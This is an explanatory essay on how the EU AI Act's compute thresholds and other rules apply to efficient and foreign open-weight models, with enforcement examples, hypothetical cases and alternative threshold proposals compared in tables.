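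News reports about ChatGPT's "designation" concern a different law, the Digital Services Act. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* explains that the Commission put ChatGPT under the act's stricter rules because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those rules would also apply to a Chinese chatbot with that many users, however little compute its model took to train. They apply to online services, so they would not cover a company that runs a downloaded model for its own staff.

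The Commission would find it difficult to designate an efficient model based on its abilities, because it measures "most advanced" against the current frontier. Models clearly below 10^25 FLOP have tended to trail that frontier by six to ten months. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox might worry the Commission a great deal without showing that the model matched the best American ones.

Designating a model for its reach looks more promising. The act allows the Commission to consider impact, and a Chinese model could have a large impact in Europe even if it is somewhat less capable than its American rivals. But users are hard to count, because a developer knows only who has an account on its own service, and nobody keeps a register of the companies that run downloaded copies.

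### Rules that depend on the use

The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems apply to finished products, not to models. Whether a product is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do, so a recruitment tool is high-risk whether its underlying model was trained with 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP. In draft guidelines described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission makes intended purpose the decisive test and treats several linked AI systems as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

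These rules don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices and toys. In general, a system sold before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

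National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many were late to prepare. According to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

Even when the high-risk rules fully apply, they won't replace the duties for systemic risk. They require a company to show that its recruitment tool works safely for recruitment, but they don't require anyone to test whether the model inside it could also help someone make a biological weapon.

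### From an Indian laboratory to a German hospital

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory in Bengaluru trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In early 2027 it publishes the parameters on a public website, under a licence that lets anyone use them for free, and it doesn't exclude Europe.

A company in Leipzig that supplies software to hospitals downloads the model and trains it further on a billion tokens of German medical text. This takes

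6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The company builds the result into a product that reads patients' records and warns doctors of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital buys the product in 2029.

As the model's provider, the laboratory needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It doesn't have to write technical documentation, appoint a representative or test the model for dangerous abilities.

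The company in Leipzig is the provider of the product but not of the model. To become the model's provider, it would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP, enough to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens, which is over 3,000 times as many as it has. Even if the laboratory had kept its compute secret, the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would correspond to training on 110 billion tokens.

The product is a medical device, so the company has to satisfy European device law whether or not AI is involved. If an outside body must assess the device under that law, the AI Act's high-risk rules also apply, provided that the company launched the product after 2 August 2028 or has significantly redesigned it since. The company must then manage the product's risks, document it, test its accuracy and security, and make sure that doctors can oversee it. This is harder because the laboratory doesn't owe the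 company any information about the model.

| Party | Role | Main duties | What would add to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in Bengaluru | Provider of the model | Copyright policy; public summary of training data | Charging for commercial use: documentation and a representative. Reaching systemic risk by compute or designation: evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Website that stores the files | Host | None as provider of the model | Releasing a model of its own |
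| Company in Leipzig | Provider of the product | Device law; high-risk rules after August 2028 | More than 10^24 FLOP of further training: duties for the modified model |
| Hospital | User of the product | Following the instructions; having trained staff oversee it | Rebuilding the product for another purpose |

By 2029, somebody has checked the sepsis warnings thoroughly, but nobody has had to check whether the same parameters, which anyone can still download, would help a criminal break into the hospital's network. If the laboratory had trained the model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^24, it would have had to check this before the company in Leipzig saw the model. The premise therefore holds in this example unless the Commission designates the model.

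### The same model in the United States

If the company were in Sacramento instead of Leipzig, California's SB 53 would not apply to the laboratory. The laboratory trained its model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% of the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier developer, so it wouldn't owe even the short transparency report. New York's and Illinois' laws use the same threshold. A small laboratory also has revenue far below $500 million, so it would avoid the heavier duties even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

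The supplier's own training, at 3 × 10^20, makes no difference to the total. All three laws define a frontier model by its compute, so they would not cover this one even if there were evidence that it was unusually dangerous.

American rules on particular uses would still apply. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and it might require clearance for the sepsis product, as it did for General Electric's portable heart monitor. Like European device law, this regulation covers the product's safety for patients and does not cover the model's other abilities.

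### The first year of European enforcement

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It first used these powers in the same month, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

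According to Mondaq, developers of some of the most advanced models received one set of requests, which covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models in use. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. For newer models, the duty to publish the summary had applied for over a year. It is one of the two duties that open-source providers can't avoid, so a good part of the industry seems to have neglected even the lightest rules.

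In an interview on which Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) is based, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She didn't name the Chinese companies, and it isn't clear whether the Commission asked them about safety or only about copyright. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. If DeepSeek or Moonshot was among those providers, it would show that the Commission already considers at least one of their models to pose systemic risk.

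The Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported around the same time that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

The AI Office also has few people to examine models. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on providers' claims, and says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

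European bodies can already test open-weight models without anyone's permission. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese models on its own protected computers, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing several, according to LB.ua, citing Politico. The research centre didn't negotiate special access with the developers. It describes the work as a scientific comparison of abilities and risks that also covers American and European models, not as enforcement. Still, the Commission would need results like these to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

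Outsiders can also report problems. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on general-purpose models. The company in Leipzig could use the last channel to report that the laboratory had published no training-data summary, but not to complain about missing safety tests, because the laboratory has no duty to carry them out.

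### Developers with nothing in Europe

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with €4 million in turnover could therefore be fined nearly four times that amount. But if it has no office, bank account or customers in the EU, the Commission may be unable to collect any of the fine, because courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' administrative penalties.

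Threatening to exclude a company from the market has more force, but only if the company earns money there. Z.ai sells access to its models, so it would lose European revenue. A laboratory that gives its parameters away would lose mainly publicity, and a recall would not delete the copies that companies have already downloaded.

Italy's action against DeepSeek is the clearest example so far of a European regulator confronting such a developer. Italy acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act. In late January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it which personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to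 them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could act within days because DeepSeek was running a service for people in Italy and collecting their data. It didn't need to know how much compute was used to train the model or what the model could do. App stores also make such a service easier to restrict, since Apple and Google have large businesses in Europe that they would put at risk by defying regulators.

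The Garante's order didn't restrict the model itself. Anyone in Italy could still download the parameters. An Italian company that ran R1 on its own servers sent no personal data to DeepSeek, so the Garante's objection didn't apply to it. Privacy law protects people from a foreign chatbot that mishandles their data, but it doesn't require anyone to examine what the underlying model can do.

### Why compute is hard to check from outside

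European regulators can crash-test a foreign car and measure its exhaust before it goes on sale. Training compute is different because it is a fact about how a model was made, like the hours worked in the car's factory.

A model's finished parameters contain no record of its training compute. A model with 50 billion active parameters has files of the same size whether its developer trained it on one trillion tokens or 30 trillion, although the training compute differs by a factor of 30. Outsiders can learn even less about a model offered only through its developer's own service, because they can't count its parameters.

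An inspector might try to work backwards from how well the model performs. Rearranging the simplified scaling law from the start gives

C = (a ÷ (L − L₀))^(1 ÷ b).

With b at 0.05, the exponent is 20, which greatly magnifies small errors in a. If the developer's methods make a 2% lower than the inspector assumes, the inspector overestimates the compute by about 50%. If they make it 5% lower, the estimate is about 2.8 times the true figure. An efficient laboratory's advantage comes from having better methods than others expect, so this approach would be least reliable for its models.

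The Commission therefore depends on records from the developer. It can request them and fine the developer for false answers, but the developer chooses how to estimate its compute and may be off by 30%. If the model was trained in Hangzhou or Bengaluru, the chip logs and cloud invoices that could expose a false figure are abroad, and the Commission can request information from the model's provider but not from the owner of a foreign data centre. An employee using the whistleblower channel might be the only realistic source of that evidence.

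European authorities can test an open-weight model's abilities more easily than they can verify the training compute that determines its legal category. The Joint Research Centre can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro and measure how well it writes attack software, but the Commission has to ask DeepSeek whether training the model took slightly more or slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

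## Proposals to move or replace the thresholds

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds agree that a fixed number will soon be out of date. They disagree about whether to raise or lower it, and about whether regulators should look at something else, such as a model's abilities, its developer's money or its number of users. Some of these changes would cover efficient models that now fall below 10^25 FLOP, while others would exempt more of them.

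### Lowering or raising the fixed line

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. *Article 51* requires it to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does so by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether the thresholds should be raised or lowered.

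The direction depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose the Commission wanted it to keep catching the abilities that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the act. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the threshold three years later should be

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

With a sixfold yearly fall, the threshold should be 4.6 × 10^22, which is below even the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. But to keep pace with the largest models, whose compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, the Commission would have to set it between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27. Thresholds set for these two aims would now differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

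In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it keeps pace with the frontier and regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover old models unless the law added a cut-off date. The centre published their advice as the opinion of outside experts, and it doesn't bind the Commission.

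Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and every smaller Chinese model would fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some models, because the Commission can designate those individually. The Commission has not shown that it is willing to use this power, which makes their answer less reassuring.

A lower threshold would cover the efficient models, but also many others. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, 19 above 10^24 and four above 10^25. The real difference was probably larger, because their data came from an Epoch AI list that leaves out many small models. Heim and Koessler add that a fixed threshold becomes more burdensome over time, because more developers with modest means cross it as training gets cheaper.

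A regulator could also lower the threshold for a single field. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That was still about a thousand times the compute used to train AlphaFold.

An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. There is no public sign that it has since adopted a delegated act on the threshold.

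### A line that follows the largest training run

Instead of revising the number by hand, legislators could tie it to the largest training run so far. If M is the compute of that run, the threshold might be

T = M ÷ 10.

In an example from Kumar and Manning, a regulator fixes M at the start of each quarter, and the rules then cover any model trained in the next three months that exceeds T.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They assumed total AI compute grows about fourfold a year and 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

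| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, all models to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP, all models to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP, all models to date | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| A tenth of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

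The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year. A moving threshold covers about 15 new models a year, which is close to the number that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine. By the same forecast, their proposed threshold of 10^26 would already cover more than 20 models by the end of 2026, and they would soon have to raise it again.

These figures don't directly predict the Commission's workload, because they include models that nobody offers in Europe and leave out modified versions. The intervals are also wide. Kumar and Manning tested their method weakly, by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023 after fitting it to data that included those years. Every actual count fell inside their intervals, but in 2021, 19 models came within a factor of ten of the largest run, against a median forecast of nine.

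Other forecasts are much less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

Developers would have trouble planning around a moving threshold, since a training run takes months and the threshold could change before it ends. Companies could also raise the threshold for everyone by announcing an enormous run, or hold it down by keeping their largest run secret. Erben and colleagues suggest following the general trend of frontier models instead of a single run, and publishing the expected range in advance. These changes would help with both problems.

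Thresholds set relative to the largest training run wouldn't help with efficient models. By February 2025, Grok-3 had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would already be above 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory that trains at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would fall further below it each year, even as its models improved. A relative threshold suits the European standard, which is relative to the frontier, but not the American one, which covers abilities that stay dangerous when better models appear. Kumar and Manning likewise say the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

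### Testing what a model can do

Since lawmakers care about what a model can do, they could base the threshold on its abilities rather than on compute. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already does this in principle, and it lets the Commission add benchmarks by delegated act. But according to LexisNexis, an internal note listed criteria for systemic risk among the matters to postpone.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also asks for an ability-based option alongside the compute threshold. It concedes that models quickly reach top scores on existing benchmarks and that there is no standard way to test them. It supports using compute as the measure for now.

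Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test for ability, then base the developer's obligations on the results. They put compute first because an initial filter has to be easy to apply and work before the model exists. The approach works well for large models, but an efficient model that stays below the compute threshold would not be tested.

Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, in order to catch developers who under-report. The same policy would help regulators find capable models that a compute threshold misses. An honest, efficient laboratory would also be investigated, and although the investigation would clear it of lying, the regulator would learn how capable its model is.

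Someone still has to run the tests, which is difficult when the developer is abroad. The developer could test its own model before release, while there is still time to add safeguards or withhold the parameters. European law doesn't require this for a model below 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator that doubted the results would need the developer's cooperation to check them. A developer that wants to comply can get help. According to Arab 48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says officials also give companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it.

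The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if a provider's answers to its questions are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, which usually means that evaluators work inside the developer's organisation. The call covers only models with systemic risk, and a laboratory in Hangzhou with no office in Europe would have to agree to let the evaluators in.

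Public institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's agreement, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro the month it was released. But by then anyone could have downloaded the parameters, so the developer could no longer hold the model back in response to a bad result. The Commission could still warn companies that use the model, and cloud services could stop offering it. Defenders could also learn from the result which kinds of attack to expect. A European ability trigger for foreign open-weight models would therefore serve mainly as a warning.

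The standard a model is tested against matters as much as who tests it. If the rules cover only models that match the best in the world, most models below 10^25 FLOP will escape them because they trail the best by six to ten months. A fixed standard, such as the ability to complete a simulated attack on a defended network without help, would cover them. It would also cover more models over time, including those of small developers, unless regulators relaxed it once defences had improved.

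### Rules for companies

An AI law could regulate developers by their revenue or research spending, regardless of any one model's compute. It would then work like the banking rules that Dean Ball contrasts with compute thresholds. The three American state laws do this only partly, since their revenue test matters only for models above 10^26 operations.

Spending on a single training run would be a poor trigger. DeepSeek's advertised $5.6 million for V3 is about an eighteenth of the $100 million minimum in California's vetoed 2024 bill. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold rewards efficiency, and it exempts larger runs as chips get cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's rough price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, a run of 10^26 would cost $70 million and fall below the bill's minimum.

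Total research spending is harder to reduce than the legal compute count, because it includes failed experiments and earlier models that the count leaves out. A year's rent for the chips DeepSeek used for V3 would be more than six times the advertised cost of the training run. A laboratory that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep paying for researchers and experiments, even if its final training run is cheap.

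A revenue threshold gives stranger results. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, has annual revenue well above $500 million, so a threshold at that level would cover its national language model but exempt a young laboratory with a far better model and hardly any customers. The American laws also count affiliates' revenue, which would bring in a laboratory controlled by a rich group but not one that only has rich investors.

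Company-based rules also depend on access to financial accounts. California can request them from a company in San Francisco, but the EU can't easily check what a privately owned laboratory in Hangzhou spends on research. Regulators could estimate that spending from known chip purchases, cloud contracts and staff numbers. A rough estimate would often be enough, because a laboratory that trains on thousands of chips and employs hundreds of researchers isn't the kind of developer that lawmakers meant to exempt. However, estimating spending wouldn't help regulators identify a small team that makes a dangerous model by modifying someone else's.

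### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes the number of people using a model as an indicator of systemic risk, because the same fault can do more damage in a model with 50 million users than in one with 500. The paper is from the same Joint Research Centre collection as the study by Erben and colleagues. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes the proposal as a technical framework for measuring and reporting the number of users. Pistillo and colleagues mention a similar idea in a draft AI law by Chinese scholars, which would single out models by compute, parameters or "scale of use".

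The AI Act's recitals, as published by Mishcon de Reya, allow a threshold to take account of how many users a model may affect. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Counting "registered" users misses companies that run downloaded copies of open-weight models, because they don't register with the developer. The Commission could ask cloud services and routing services such as OpenRouter how many European businesses use each model. Their answers would miss private copies but would probably include any model popular enough to matter.

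User numbers are also a poor guide to some dangers. They suit harms that grow with use, such as a biased answer repeated in thousands of recruitment decisions, but an attacker who uses a model to break into a power company needs only one copy. Nobody has user numbers before release, so Heim and Koessler would combine them with compute to catch widely used models rather than use them as a first filter. A threshold based only on user numbers would also penalise a good, cheap product for being popular.

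### Regulating uses only

The most radical proposal is to drop model thresholds and regulate how people use the models. California's Governor Newsom partly made this argument when he vetoed the 2024 bill. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

Rules on how a system is used or what it produces are the right level of control for many models that need little compute. The Dutch benefits algorithm took hardly any computation, and a rule on how officials assess fraud would have applied to it. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, in force from 2 December 2026, likewise applies whether the image model took 10^20 or 10^25 FLOP to train. According to Mondaq, providers may not sell such a system unless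 it has adequate technical safeguards against producing these images.

Rules on AI use work through a known company with a known product. They don't help against a criminal who downloads a model to write attack software, since the attack is already illegal. Supporters can reply that the law treats most tools this way, and that police should pursue the attacker and not the toolmaker. This is reasonable for crimes that courts can punish and whose damage companies can repair. Prevention matters much more for an attack that kills thousands of people, and only the developer can test an open-weight model before everybody has it.

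European legislators haven't followed this route. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that their 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses but left those on general-purpose models on schedule. The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers over some products built on such models, including the power to carry out inspections and impose continuing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

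### What wider duties would cost

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, as well as the Swiss public model Apertus and probably SK Telecom's A.X K2. Without a revenue test, a university consortium would have the same systemic-risk duties as Google. Erben and colleagues warn that a low threshold would most burden smaller developers and research institutions that use their models.

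There is no widely accepted estimate of what the systemic-risk duties cost a small developer. The nearest official figures are for high-risk products and date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. It expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures were for a finished product with one purpose. Testing whether a general-purpose model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks requires rarer specialists and much more computing.

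A made-up figure shows why the burden is uneven. Suppose the duties cost every developer $500,000, enough for a few specialists and some testing. At $7 million for 10^25 operations, the comparison with the price of the training run is:

| Training compute | Approximate price of the run | $500,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | $350,000 | 143% |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.5 million | 14% |
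| 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | 0.7% |

Real costs would rise somewhat with model size, but many of the tasks are the same for every developer. A small developer who couldn't pay might exclude Europe in its licence. The hospital software company in Leipzig would then lose a cheap model it could have adapted for sepsis warnings, and might have to buy a more expensive American one or abandon the product, which would also hurt patients.

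The 2026 amendment extended the act's relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, as Mondaq reports, but it didn't exempt them from the systemic-risk duties. A better remedy would be to lower the threshold and require less of the developers who cross it. Kumar and Manning suggest making duties more proportionate for less risky models, and Heim and Koessler see thresholds mainly as a reason for notice and further scrutiny. A developer above 10^24 FLOP might only have to notify the Commission and provide a copy of the model for testing. This would add little work for the developer, which has to estimate its compute anyway, and the full duties would apply only if the tests found cause for concern. The Commission would have to do the testing, and its evaluation unit has 36 people.

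### Three models under each rule

This section compares the proposals using three hypothetical models. A Chinese laboratory short of advanced chips publishes the parameters of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A national programme publishes a model for its country's languages, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A small team uses about 10^18 FLOP to train an offline speech model for a rural clinic.

| Rule | Chinese open-weight model | National model | Offline speech model |
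|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line lowered to 10^24 | Caught by compute | Not caught | Not caught |
| Fixed line raised to 10^26 | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| A tenth of the largest run | Not caught; the line is above 10^25 | Not caught | Not caught |
| Ability tests | Perhaps caught by a fixed standard, probably not by comparison with the frontier | Probably not caught | Not caught |
| Company revenue or research spending | Probably caught by spending; revenue varies | Caught if a large company builds it | Not caught |
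| Number of users | Caught if enough businesses register or cloud services report them | Caught only if it becomes popular in Europe | Not caught |
| Uses only | Risky products caught, but not the model | Risky products caught, but not the model | Caught if the clinic's product has a high-risk use |
| Should it be caught? | Yes, for a test; full duties only if the test finds dangerous abilities | Not for the model; yes for risky products | Only for a risky use |

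The Chinese model is worth testing because recent models in its compute range have come within a year of the frontier, and some have worrying cyber skills. Compute alone doesn't justify imposing the full duties on it, since a threshold at that level would also cover a public research model with no such skills.

The national model is a harder case. If efficiency improves threefold a year, 5 × 10^23 FLOP can train a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 FLOP about two years and nine months earlier. A programme with less experience than the leading laboratories would get a less capable model from the same compute, and governments have already had years to study models of that ability. Making the programme pay more for compliance than for training would be hard to defend unless a test had found a specific danger.

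Any plausible compute threshold would correctly exempt the speech model, since one low enough to cover it would also cover almost every other AI model. If the clinic uses it to record patients' symptoms, somebody should check that it transcribes drug names correctly, and a rule on medical products can require that check regardless of training compute.
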